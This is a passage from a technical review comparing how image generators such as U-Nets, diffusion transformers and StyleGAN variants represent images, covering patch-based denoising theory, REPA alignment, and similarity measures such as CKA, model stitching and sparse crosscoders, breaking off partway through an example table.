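Kamb and Ganguli's theory, described in the section on padding, also rests on locality, together with equivariance. Its matching rule fits on one line. For one pixel, let c_j be the centre pixel of training patch j, d_j the distance between that patch and the noisy patch around the pixel, and s the strength of the noise. Apart from a rescaling of the patches, the best local estimate is

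estimate = Σ_j w_j c_j, with w_j proportional to exp(−d_j² / 2s²)

Suppose there are only two training patches, one with a white centre (1) at squared distance 1 and one with a black centre (0) at squared distance 3. With s² = 1, the white patch gets 73% of the weight, so the estimate is 0.73. With s² = 0.1, it gets more than 99.9%, so the estimate is almost 1. As the noise falls, the estimate for each pixel approaches the centre value of a single training patch.

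A denoiser that is equivariant but not local can only produce training images and shifted copies of them. One that is local but not equivariant can combine patches from different training images, but each patch must come from the same location in the training image. One that is both can use patches from any location. Kamb and Ganguli illustrate the combined case with 3×3 patches and a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. Every finished pixel must have the majority colour in its 3×3 neighbourhood. A lone black pixel on white is impossible, because eight of the nine pixels are white, but a straight boundary between black and white is possible, as are a huge number of other patterns that are not in the training set.

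The patch size, fitted to the trained networks, shrinks as denoising proceeds and is below about 5 pixels in the last third of the process. Distant parts of an image then develop independently, which explains familiar faults such as the three-legged trousers that networks trained on pictures of clothes sometimes drew. The theory predicted the same extra legs from the same starting noise.

Attention breaks the theory's locality assumption, but Kamb and Ganguli applied the theory unchanged to a published U-Net with attention layers, trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. The theory explained a median of 77% of the variation across 100 images, compared with 48% for the theory of a perfect denoiser. For U-Nets and ResNets without attention, they report 90% on the same dataset in their results section and 95% for the best model in their abstract. The network with attention often drew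 a coherent object where the theory predicted a loose patchwork with the same colours and shapes. The drop from 90% to 77% can't be attributed to attention alone, because the network with attention came from another developer and Kamb and Ganguli did not fit the patch size to it.

### Attention as a choice of context

Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026), in *How Do DiTs Denoise?*, connect the patch theory with transformers. They describe any local denoiser as gathering context from some of the patches, then predicting the clean patch from that context. In Kamb and Ganguli's theory, the context is a square around the pixel. Kang and colleagues propose that in a transformer, attention gathers the context and the MLP predicts the clean patch.

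They tested the first half of this by limiting the input to a trained transformer. For each target patch, they ranked all other patches by the attention they got, averaged over all layers. They let the transformer use only the top-ranked patches and measured how much worse it denoised the target than with the whole image. They compared this ranking with rankings that stay the same for every image, such as ranking by distance from the target.

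At low noise, choosing patches by the model's attention to the image at hand gave better context than any fixed ranking, and the advantage was clear when the transformer received 32 patches. At high noise, choosing them by distance worked as well or better, especially on ImageNet. This qualifies An and colleagues' finding that attention maps hardly change from image to image. They compared the maps by eye, on much smaller images, and faint differences may still matter for fine detail. The context needed to stay below a given error also widened with the noise. This agrees with Kamb and Ganguli's finding that patches shrink as the noise falls, although the networks and methods are different.

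The ranking also carried over between models. Patches selected by the attention of a transformer with 131 million weights were useful context for a separate one with 459 million. This suggests that the choice of context depends mainly on the images and the noise, so comparing it is unlikely to reveal much about how two transformers trained on the same data differ.

The data may even be enough to produce locality without an architecture that enforces it. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* describes a denoiser by Lukoianov and colleagues that uses the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser for a given set of images, to select its context. Each row of the filter gives the weight of every input pixel in computing one output pixel, and thresholding the row gives a mask of which pixels to use. Nearby pixels in photographs resemble each other, so the masks tend to be local. A transformer that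 becomes local as its training set grows would be learning the same regularity that is built into a convolution.

Kang and colleagues also tested what different weights control by fine-tuning face generators on related collections of faces and copying some of the changed weights back into the original models. Copying only the query and key weights changed the pictures little, while copying the value weights, the attention layers' output weights and the MLPs gave them more of the new style and face shapes. The query and key weights, which determine where information comes from, were thus partly reusable, and most of the new appearance lay in the other weights.

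### Where image content is easiest to read

Both designs hold information about what an image shows, as well as about its pixels. To find it, researchers compare a layer with the features of a network that is good at recognising images, such as DINOv2. The best-known method, representation alignment (REPA), also uses this comparison as an extra training goal. A small added network h maps each patch's activations to the size of DINOv2's features, and training raises the similarity between the two:

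L = −E[ (1/N) Σ_n sim( h(activations of patch n), DINOv2 features of patch n ) ]

Here N is the number of patches, and the DINOv2 features come from the clean image. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96.

This score measures how easily a small network, h, can recover DINOv2's features from the layer. Because h can transform the layer's activations, the layer doesn't have to store those features in the same form as DINOv2, and two architectures could score equally well while encoding them differently.

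The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why REPA needed changes to work on U-Nets. A transformer's grid has the same size throughout, so REPA could use an intermediate layer as it was. In a U-Net, the shallow layers hold fine texture, and the deep ones hold more abstract content on coarser grids. U-REPA, the version for U-Nets, therefore aligns the middle of the network and enlarges the output of the small added network. It also adds a manifold loss.

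On ImageNet, REPA reached an FID of 1.42 after 800 passes through the data, and U-REPA reached nearly the same score, 1.41, after 400. The halved training time does not prove that a U-Net's content is easier to read, because U-Nets already trained faster than transformers even without alignment. FID is computed from the finished images, so it cannot be used to tell which layer holds the most content. A direct comparison would take a U-Net and a transformer trained without alignment, fit the same small network h at every layer of each, and plot the similarity against depth at a fixed noise level, because the same layer may hold different content at different denoising steps.

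After alignment training, such a plot would be much harder to interpret, since the training itself raises the score at the chosen layer.

### How alignment changes a representation

SARA examined how a layer's activations spread over different directions. According to the survey by Xu and colleagues, the 50 strongest directions held 82.6% of the total strength in a model trained with REPA, against 63.9% in DINOv2. The aligned model matched its teacher, DINOv2, patch by patch but arranged its content along fewer directions. A few oversized channels, like the massive activations described earlier, could also produce such a concentration. The comparison lacks the share for the same transformer trained without REPA, which would show whether the alignment caused the concentration or merely failed to remove it.

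HASTE, a related method, switches the alignment loss off partway through training. It is based on a comparison of the directions in which the alignment loss and the ordinary denoising loss push the weights. Alignment may help for about the first 200,000 training steps. Over the next 200,000, the two directions become nearly perpendicular, so alignment neither helps nor hurts. Later, it can erase fine detail that the denoising loss pushes the model to add, because DINOv2's features don't contain that detail.

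Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffold Then Internalize*, reversed the direction of REPA by feeding DINOv2's features into the transformer. They used SiT, a diffusion transformer that learns the direction from noise to image. To find where the features help, they first supplied them during generation too, which is only possible if the finished image is already known. Replacing a layer's complete output ruined generation, with an FID of 212.5, because the later layers no longer received the noisy image. Replacing only the attention values gave an FID of 4.6, and replacing only the keys gave 12.4. The features were thus most useful as the content that attention moves between patches, while the model's own queries and keys determined how that content moved.

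Fu and colleagues replaced the keys and values of one layer early in training. A usable generator has to work without these substitutes, so they then restored the model's own keys and values and trained them to match the substitutes. Without guidance (a sampling technique that strengthens the match between an image and its label), an ordinary SiT reached an FID of 8.30 after 7 million steps. REPA reached 7.90 after 400,000 steps, and the two methods combined reached 8.22 after 160,000.

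These generators have the same layers and number of weights as an ordinary SiT when they make images, and two of them have almost the same FID. They differ only in training, where at least one layer was trained to hold particular content. Anyone comparing a U-Net with a transformer therefore has to check whether either was trained with alignment, because otherwise a difference caused by the training goal may look like one caused by the architecture. Researchers train sparse autoencoders on diffusion models to identify the features that changed, which neither the similarity score nor the 50 strongest directions would do.

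### Position codes and compressed inputs

Some transformers add a position code to each patch at the input. Many recent ones use rotary position codes, which act inside every attention layer. They group the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the patch's position. Position then affects the score of a query and a key through the difference between their angles. If the angle grows by 10° per column, patches in columns 5 and 8 are at 50° and 80°, and patches in columns 20 and 23 are at 200° and 230°. The difference is 30° in both cases, so the code affects both scores in the same way.

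This is a phase code for position, like the one Karras and colleagues inferred from StyleGAN3's feature maps, except that engineers build it in. Its location is known, so researchers can disturb it in one layer at a time and see how much the picture changes. FreeFlux (2025) does this to find which layers depend on position. A large change shows that the layer uses the code. A small change is harder to interpret, because earlier layers may already have encoded the position in the patches' contents, and later layers can partly compensate for the disturbance.

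Perturbing the rotary position embeddings also reveals little about a U-Net, which usually has none. A fairer comparison would train the same kind of probe to read coordinates from both networks at the same denoising step. Zhou and colleagues trained such a probe on one U-Net.

*Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* applies the repair from StyleGAN3 to Stable Diffusion, so it is a natural place to look for a change from magnitude to phase maps. The better evidence would be feature maps from the original and repaired U-Nets, taken at the same layer and denoising step and generated from the same starting noise. An equivariance score would not settle the question, just as it did not for StyleGAN3. If the repair required retraining, the comparison would also need at least one retrained copy of the unrepaired model to account for the effects of retraining.

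Stable Diffusion also differs from the networks in the Jacobian studies in that it denoises a compressed version of the image, made by a separate network called a variational autoencoder (VAE). Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, that this compression discards fine texture and sharp edges that the diffusion model can't recover, and that engineers train the VAE to reconstruct images, a different goal from the diffusion model's. The Jacobian of such a model describes the compressed version, so a pattern that looks irregular there may become a smooth ripple in the picture, or the reverse.

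An and colleagues avoided this complication by working on pixels, without a VAE. Their 32×32 images give the transformer 1,024 patches, as many as a common design that compresses 512×512 images, but each patch is a single colour pixel rather than a small block of compressed numbers. Their finding that the ripples are missing therefore covers transformers that work on small images in pixels. Extending it to most of the transformers in use would require repeating the test on compressed images and converting the eigenvectors back into pictures.

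## Scores that compare whole layers

REPA's cosine score needs a small trained network to map a generator's layer to DINOv2's features. Other scores compare two layers directly, and they might reveal that StyleGAN3 differs internally from StyleGAN2 even if nobody had noticed a fault in the images. These scores can't work channel by channel, because two layers often have different numbers of channels, and channel 12 in one network has no counterpart in the other.

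### Comparing inputs instead of channels

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, run the same inputs through both networks and measure, within each network, how similar every pair of inputs looks. With 1,000 images, a layer of 64 channels and a layer of 512 channels both produce a table of 1,000 × 1,000 similarities. The similarity of two inputs is the sum, over all channels, of the product of their activations. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the two tables agree:

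CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two layers' activations, with one row per input, one column per channel, and each channel's average subtracted. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the score.

For example, suppose an object can be in four positions around a ring, and two layers encode which one. The first layer uses a phase code with two channels, which places the positions on a circle, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The second layer uses a magnitude code with four channels, one per position. The channel for the current position is 1 and the others are 0, which is called a one-hot vector. After subtracting the averages, the similarities are:

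| Similarity of a position to | Circle | One-hot |
|---|---|---|
| itself | 1 | 0.75 |
| each of its two neighbours | 0 | −0.25 |
| the opposite position | −1 | −0.25 |

Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 1 for each position (0.75 from the position itself and 0.25 from the opposite one), or 4 in total. The squared entries add up to 8 for the circle and 3 for the one-hot code. The CKA is therefore 4/√(8·3), or about 0.82, even though the two codes are different, so a high score doesn't show that two layers use the same kind of code.

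### SVCCA, Procrustes distance and stitching

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first drops the directions in which each layer's activations vary little, typically keeping 99% of the variation. It then finds the weighted sums of channels in one layer that correlate most strongly with weighted sums in the other, and averages these correlations. Like CKA, SVCCA is unaffected by rotation, but it is also unaffected by stretching, as long as the same directions are kept in the first step. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score unaffected by every reversible linear change gives the same result for all layers with at least as many channels as there are inputs, so it is useless for comparing them.

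Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between two sets of activations after both are centred and scaled to the same overall size, and one is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible. The squared distance ranges from 0, for a perfect fit, to 2.

The table gives the three scores for the ring example and for the two-channel generators described at the start, where A encodes a face's position along a line and B encodes it along a half-circle.

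| Pair of layers | Linear CKA | SVCCA | Squared Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, and the same circle rotated | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circle, and the circle with one channel tripled | 0.78 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Circle and one-hot | 0.82 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Generators A and B | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

Only the last two rows involve a change from a phase code to a magnitude code, and no column cleanly separates them from the other rows. The tripled channel is the biggest change by CKA, although the next layer could undo the tripling by dividing one weight by three.

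Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers take the first layers of network A and the last layers of network B and train a small map, often linear, to join them. If the combined network works nearly as well as B, then A's layer holds what B needs in a form that a simple map can extract. The result can depend on the direction. A linear map turns the one-hot code into the circle exactly. In the other direction, the best linear map gives 0.75 for the right position, 0.25 for the neighbours and −0.25 for the opposite one. But a layer that subtracts 0.25 and then sets negative values to zero would recover the one-hot code up to a scale, so stitching can succeed between two different kinds of code.

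### Shared inputs for two generators

All these scores require both networks to process the same inputs. This is easy for image classifiers, which accept any photograph, but hard for GANs, which accept only latent vectors. StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 generate unrelated faces from the same vector, as do two training runs of the same design, so the two tables of similarities would describe different pictures.

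One solution is inversion, which recovers a picture's latent vector. Creswell and Bharath (2018), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, used it to compare GANs by how well they reproduced images. For StyleGAN, *Comparing the latent space of generative models* (2022) describes a network trained to find vectors in the space W. A researcher could invert the same 1,000 photographs in both generators, then compute CKA between any two layers.

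The inversion adds errors, however, and Alaluf and colleagues found them larger in StyleGAN3 than in StyleGAN2. A low CKA between the two could therefore mean that the networks encode faces differently, or just that the inversion was less accurate for one of them. Using only photographs that both generators reproduce well would reduce this problem, but it would restrict the comparison to faces that are easy to invert.

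Diffusion models are easier to compare because a denoiser takes an image as input. The usual procedure, described in *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024), is to take a real image, add a chosen amount of noise, run the U-Net once and record the activations after each block. For a fair comparison, both networks should get the same image with the same noise. Matching the step number isn't enough, because the amount of noise at a given step depends on each model's schedule. If the models work on compressed images from different VAEs, they can share the original image but not the input.

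Researchers can also compare two diffusion models as they generate images from the same starting noise. The models' inputs drift apart once their estimates differ, so the comparison gets less exact with every step. The drift may be small for well-trained models, since the U-Nets that Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained generated nearly identical faces.

The 2024 procedure then averages each feature map over all positions. Averaging could hide the change that StyleGAN3 made. A wave that completes a whole number of cycles across the map has the same average wherever its crests lie, so averaging erases its phase. To keep the phase, researchers would have to treat every position of every channel as a separate number, which would make the layers extremely wide.

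### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

The best-known CKA comparison of two architectures used classifiers. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared vision transformers (ViTs) with ResNets, mostly after training on JFT-300M, a very large image collection. They computed CKA for every pair of layers, both within each network and between the two, and plotted the scores as heatmaps.

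Early and late layers were much more alike in a ViT than in a ResNet, whose heatmap split into distinct stages. The lower half of 60 ResNet layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's layers, and the upper half resembled the next third. The last third of the ViT's layers did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet. Raghu and colleagues suggest that these layers mainly process the class token, an extra token that collects information for the final label.

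They then looked for causes. In the first ViT block, some attention heads gather information from nearby patches and others from the whole image. The larger the area a group of heads drew from, the less its output resembled the early ResNet layers. The team also trained ViTs without residual connections in one block. Layers before that block no longer resembled those after it, and removing the connections from a middle block lowered accuracy by 4%. This experiment changes the architecture and measures the effect, so it supports a causal claim better than the heatmaps do.

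The heatmaps come from single trained networks, so they don't show how much a second run would differ. The main contrast is unlikely to be due to chance, because the stage pattern appears in several networks of each type, but fractions such as "the lowest quarter" are less certain.

Recent studies of image generators have mostly used CKA to compare blocks within one model. *DiverseDiT* (2026) reports that the blocks of the diffusion transformer SiT become less alike during training, and that aligning one block with an outside network such as DINOv2 makes that block differ more from the others. According to *DiverseDiT++* (2026), the blocks became less alike between 5,000 and 450,000 training steps, and the pattern was similar at different denoising steps. *Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor* (2025) compared the blocks of Stable Diffusion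 on 5,000 captioned photographs and found that strong text guidance lowered the similarity between every pair. A CKA comparison of a U-Net with a transformer would therefore have to match the training length, the alignment method and the guidance, since each of these changes the scores even when the architecture stays the same.

### How much two training runs differ

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple check for any similarity score. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional classifier from different random initializations, then checked whether the score rated each layer in one copy as most similar to the layer at the same position in another, as it should.

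| Score | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA (two versions) | 9.9% and 15.1% |
| CCA, without the first step of SVCCA (two versions) | 1.4% and 10.6% |

SVCCA did little better than guessing, which would succeed about one time in ten. On transformers trained for translation, all the scores did reasonably well. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed the result for CKA on five ResNet-18 classifiers.

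This check shows that CKA can recognise a layer despite the random start, but not how large a difference between two designs must be to count as real. For that, a researcher needs a seed baseline from several runs of each design. With four runs each of StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, for example, the researcher computes CKA for every pair of runs at a chosen layer, then subtracts the average for pairs of different designs from the average for pairs of the same design. If the architecture matters, the result should be clearly positive.

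To test whether chance could produce the difference, one can split the eight networks into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and recompute the difference each time. By chance alone, the true split would give the largest difference about 3% of the time. Three runs per design allow only 10 splits, so this probability can't fall below 10%, and two runs per design allow only 3. Meeting the usual 5% standard therefore takes at least four runs per design. At 1024×1024, four runs each of StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3-T would take about 10,700 GPU hours, based on the training times that Karras and colleagues reported. Smaller images would take much less time.

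A real difference between architectures can appear as clusters in the scores. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), both SVCCA and CKA scores for recurrent networks, which process sequences, clustered by architecture on three tasks.

Untrained networks are another useful baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained language models and 0.864 between randomly initialised ones, so similar architectures can evidently look alike before training. Kornblith and colleagues, however, found that trained classifiers were much less similar to untrained ones than to each other. A claim that training made two generators alike therefore requires comparing their CKA with that of untrained copies, as well as with the seed baseline.

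### Criticism of the scores

CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, because it weights each direction by its variance. Suppose a layer's activations have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 50 others. Deleting those 50 directions removes a third of the total variance, yet the CKA between the original and the reduced layer is 0.998. If StyleGAN3's waves were weak compared with a few strong magnitude signals, CKA might not detect them.

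*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), by Ding and colleagues, raised this kind of objection and tested whether networks that a score rates as different also behave differently. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) summarises Ding and colleagues' finding that Procrustes distance generally followed changes in behaviour better than CKA did. But for image classifiers trained from different random starts, neither score predicted accuracy well on 16 kinds of corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones. The rank correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.17 for Procrustes distance and from −0.15 to 0.16 for CKA, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

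Davari and colleagues, whose 2022 work the same survey describes, modified the representations of several layers so that the CKA between them took on values chosen in advance, while the network's behaviour barely changed. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports a related stitching experiment, in which the joining map was trained with an extra penalty on CKA and the stitched network kept a high accuracy with a low CKA. A low score therefore doesn't prove that two layers work differently. These results are weaker evidence of how often such cases arise in ordinary training, since the researchers searched for them on purpose.

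Defenders of CKA point to the layer-matching test, where *Deconfounded Representation Similarity* argues that CKA finds consistent layers across training runs and Procrustes distance does not. The paper also proposes a corrected CKA that adjusts for similarities already present in the inputs. For instance, almost any network will treat two pictures with white backgrounds as similar, which raises the score for reasons unrelated to learning.

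The later *ReSi* benchmark (2024) tests many scores at once on images, language and graphs. According to *From Layers to Networks* (2026), it includes 14 architectures, each trained ten times on seven datasets. Some of its tests check whether a score ranks the 45 pairs of same-architecture networks in the same order as their differences in accuracy or outputs. *From Layers to Networks* compares its own method with 24 others on *ReSi* and notes that a score's performance depends heavily on the task.

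Such tests can't settle which score would detect a change like StyleGAN3's. They use differences in behaviour as the ground truth, but the generators of interest here produce equally good pictures with different internals. A suitable benchmark would need networks whose encodings differ in a known way, for example one with layers built to store position as a phase and another with layers built to store it as a magnitude.

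### Whether all models converge on one representation

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on the same representation of the world as they improve, whatever their architecture, training data or type of input. If this were true without qualification, then as generators improved, their architecture would have less effect on what they represent.

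Their main evidence compares image models with language models. The image model processes the images from a set of image–caption pairs, and the language model processes the captions. For each pair, the overlap is the share of its 10 nearest neighbours in the image model that are also among its 10 nearest in the language model. This overlap is higher for more capable language models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but acknowledges that the different scores disagree and that nobody has established what the models are converging on.

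Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that part of the trend comes from network size. Wide layers can get high similarity scores by chance. For two layers of random numbers, with d channels each and n inputs, linear CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 512 channels and 5,000 images, this is 0.09. A test for phase codes would need to keep every position of the feature map. For a 64×64 map with 512 channels, d is then over 2 million and the expected score is above 0.99. Some versions of CKA, such as the one Raghu and colleagues used, correct for this.

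Depth adds to the problem because researchers often report the highest score over all pairs of layers. Comparing two 12-layer networks gives 144 chances for a high score, and comparing two 48-layer networks gives 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair each image with a random caption and run the complete analysis, repeating this 200 times. The score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed becomes the new zero. If that threshold is 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 becomes (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.20, and a raw score of 0.45 becomes 0.

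They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

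Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the negative half of this conclusion. The correction for the highest score over all layers subtracts more from models with richer representations, so it can remove a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 language models, it reversed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed middle or final layers instead, the corrected CKA still had a trend in the original direction. They consider it an open question whether models converge on the same overall arrangement of inputs.

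*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) also challenged the evidence from neighbours, repeating the comparison with up to 15 million images. With more candidates, a given item had a closer match in both the image model and the language model, but the two matches were often different. Shi and colleagues reply that 10 neighbours out of 15 million lie much closer together than 10 out of 1,000, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. When they raised the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed nearly stable.

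*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds its results compatible with convergence that is real but depends on architecture, and closer to shared statistics of the training text than to a common abstract representation, though it can't decide between these readings. By contrast, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that the training goal matters more than architecture or size for whether similarities between models hold from one image collection to another. This would support the view that two denoisers with different architectures could end up with similar representations.

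However, the main tests provide little evidence about convolutions. Gröger and colleagues read each image model through its class token, so these models were transformers, as were the language models. Even two models that agree fully on neighbours can use different types of code. In the example of generators A and B, the line and the half-circle put the five face positions in the same order of distance, so every position has the same nearest neighbours in both and the overlap is perfect.

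*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a variant of CKA limited to near neighbours. It reports that classifiers that are more robust to manipulated images have representations closer to those of a diffusion model, but notes that these classifiers' higher accuracy on unmanipulated images might explain this.

Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues (2024), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, used linear maps to stitch together the latent spaces of five generators of 64×64 celebrity faces, including a GAN with the StyleGAN2 design and a diffusion model. The GAN can't take in a photograph, so they trained its maps on faces it had generated, whose latent vectors are known. As a baseline, they used a "random encoder" that gives each image an arbitrary vector.

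Two encoders worked well with every other model's decoder. One belonged to a normalizing flow, a generator made of reversible steps, and the other to a VQ-VAE, which compresses images into entries from a learned list. Badrinath and colleagues took this as support for the idea that better generators have more similar latent spaces. But the encoders of the diffusion model and an ordinary VAE barely beat the random encoder. The researchers attribute this to the VAE's loss of detail and to the diffusion model's "latent" being only a heavily noised picture. Because every picture from the GAN's decoder looked like a face whatever the input, a plausible face alone is not evidence of a good match.

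Their experiment also compares only the spaces the generators start from, so it does not show whether the layers that produce the image resemble each other.

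## Matching individual features across models

Scores such as CKA can show that two layers differ, but not how. To find out, researchers have to pair individual units or learned features across the two networks and see which ones have no counterpart. GAN Dissection allowed only an indirect comparison, by counting how many units in each generator matched a label from a fixed list. Newer methods pair the units directly, without labels.

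### Units that recur in different networks

In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues searched eight vision networks for units that respond to the same thing. Three are generators: BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, which uses StyleGAN3's layers. The other five are recognition networks, including ResNets and vision transformers. Some were trained with class labels, some with captions and some without labels.

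GANs can't take in photographs, so the comparison uses images made by the generator. The researchers fed the generator 1,600 random inputs and recorded its feature maps as it made the images. They then ran the images through a recognition network and recorded that network's feature maps. For each pair of units, one from each network, they enlarged the smaller map to the size of the larger and computed the correlation over all images and positions. A correlation of 1 means the two maps rise and fall together. Scale doesn't affect the correlation, so a unit with values between 0 and 1 can match one with values between 0 and 300.

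Every unit has a best partner, even if the match is poor, so the researchers kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five best partners. For example, a sky unit in the generator may correlate best with a recognition unit for the colour blue. If five other generator units correlate better with the blue unit, the rule removes the pair.

They repeated this for all five recognition networks and kept the generator units that had a partner in every one. Because a network may have several units for the same thing, they then grouped generator units that matched each other. About 50 concepts typically remained. For pictures of the tench, a fish, these included the fish and a person's head, hand and shirt, but also contours, shading and skin tone. GAN Dissection had no labels for contour or shading units, because contours and shading are not objects, parts or materials.

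Matched units can help guide image generation. The researchers ran a photograph of a dog through a recognition network and recorded the activation maps of its matched units. They then searched for the latent vector that made a StyleGAN2 trained on cats produce the most similar maps in the partner units, and the result was a cat in the dog's pose. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, adding the matched units to the search for a latent vector in StyleGAN-XL raised reconstruction accuracy from 13.99 to 15.42 dB, which is roughly 28% less squared error. Because changing the latent vector affects all the generator's units, these results don't show that any single matched unit causes its concept to appear.

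A StyleGAN2 generator has thousands of channels, so most of its units evidently do not have partners in all five networks. Some of the unmatched units may track details that a generator needs but a recognition network can ignore, such as the exact position of a strand of hair. Others may represent one part of a concept that the network spreads over many channels. A unit can also have partners in four of the networks but be excluded because it has none in the fifth. An unmatched unit is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a new kind of representation.

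A recognition network could help compare two generators indirectly. A researcher could match units in StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 to units in the same recognition network, using each generator's own images, and look for recognition units that have a match in only one generator. The two generators would not have to produce the same faces, so this would avoid the errors of inversion. To attribute a missing match to the architecture, the researcher would also need a seed baseline, which is the number of matches that change between two training runs of the same architecture.

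This method would probably miss StyleGAN3's waves, however, because correlation depends on how the waves line up. Two maps with the same 8-pixel wave have a correlation of 1 if their crests coincide, 0.71 if one is shifted by a pixel, and 0 if it is shifted by two pixels. But maps two pixels apart are the kind of pair that together encode a phase.

### Shared units in larger models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, repeated the search on much larger networks. For images, they matched units in one-step diffusion transformers with units in three families of recognition transformers, OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio. The networks ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion weights. The team resampled the feature maps for 50,000 generated images to a common grid and kept a pair only if each unit was the other's best match.

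The number of shared units grew as a power of the total number of units x:

R = c · x^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

Larger networks have more shared units, but because α is below 1, these make up a smaller fraction of the network. The networks studied range from about 40,000 to 600,000 units, a 15-fold increase. With α = 0.6, the number of shared units grows by a factor of 15^0.6, or about 5.1, so their share falls to about a third of its original value. Language models followed the same pattern. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend, and the trend also disappeared when the team mismatched the inputs to the two networks, so the matching procedure alone does not create it.

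The researchers explain the pattern by limited capacity, since a network encodes more features than it has units. It gives the most important features their own units, as other networks do, and packs the rest into mixtures that differ from network to network. If the importance of the r-th feature falls as 1/r^β, their theory predicts that the number of features with their own unit grows as N^(1/β), where N is the number of units. With β = 2, doubling the number of such features takes four times as many units.

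The theory also predicts that shared units become purer in larger networks while the rest stay mixed. To test this, the team showed the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each unit most and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. As networks grew, the proportion of units with one clear meaning rose among shared units and fell among the others. GPT-5.4 was a reasonably reliable judge, correctly predicting which unseen images would activate a unit 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

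One family, DINOv3, showed no steady trend. Its developers constrained the intermediate layers during training, and Dravid's team suspects that this changed how the units divide up the features. If so, training methods can change the number of shared units, just as architecture can.

Differences in network size can distort a comparison of generators. StyleGAN3-R has twice as many feature maps as StyleGAN3-T, so a smaller share of its units might match for that reason alone, if the same law holds for convolutional GANs, which the 2026 study did not include. The lists of matches also depend on the images. When Dravid and colleagues matched the same two recognition networks on real and on generated images, the generated images produced about 93% as many matches, but only about 80% of the matches in either list appeared in both. A difference between two generators that is smaller than this mismatch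 could come from their images instead of their architecture.

### One dictionary for two models

Matching units can't find a concept that lies across many channels. Sparse autoencoders address this by treating a concept as a direction, meaning a fixed combination of channels. If x is the list of channel values at one position, a sparse autoencoder approximates it as

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i

Here b is a constant, d_i is the direction for feature i, and f_i is the strength of that feature at this position, which can't be negative. The encoder, a single layer, computes the strengths from x. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to reduce

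‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature activations so that only a few features are active at any position. The dictionary can have many times more features than the layer has channels.

Two autoencoders trained on two networks produce two dictionaries whose features are not paired. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training one dictionary on both networks at once. Their crosscoder computes a single list of strengths from both networks' activations on the same input, but has a separate direction for each feature in each network. The quantity to reduce becomes

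‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σ_i f_i (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

The networks can have different numbers of channels, because a feature counts as the same in both if it is active on the same inputs, whatever its direction in each. The lengths of its direction vectors, ‖d_i^A‖ and ‖d_i^B‖, show how much each network uses it. The relative norm, ‖d_i^A‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖), is 0.5 for a feature that both use equally, 1 for one that only A uses, and 0 for one that only B uses.

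As an example, take a layer of two channels in network A, a layer of three channels in network B, and a dictionary with three features:

| Feature | Strength at this position | Direction in A | Direction in B | Relative norm |
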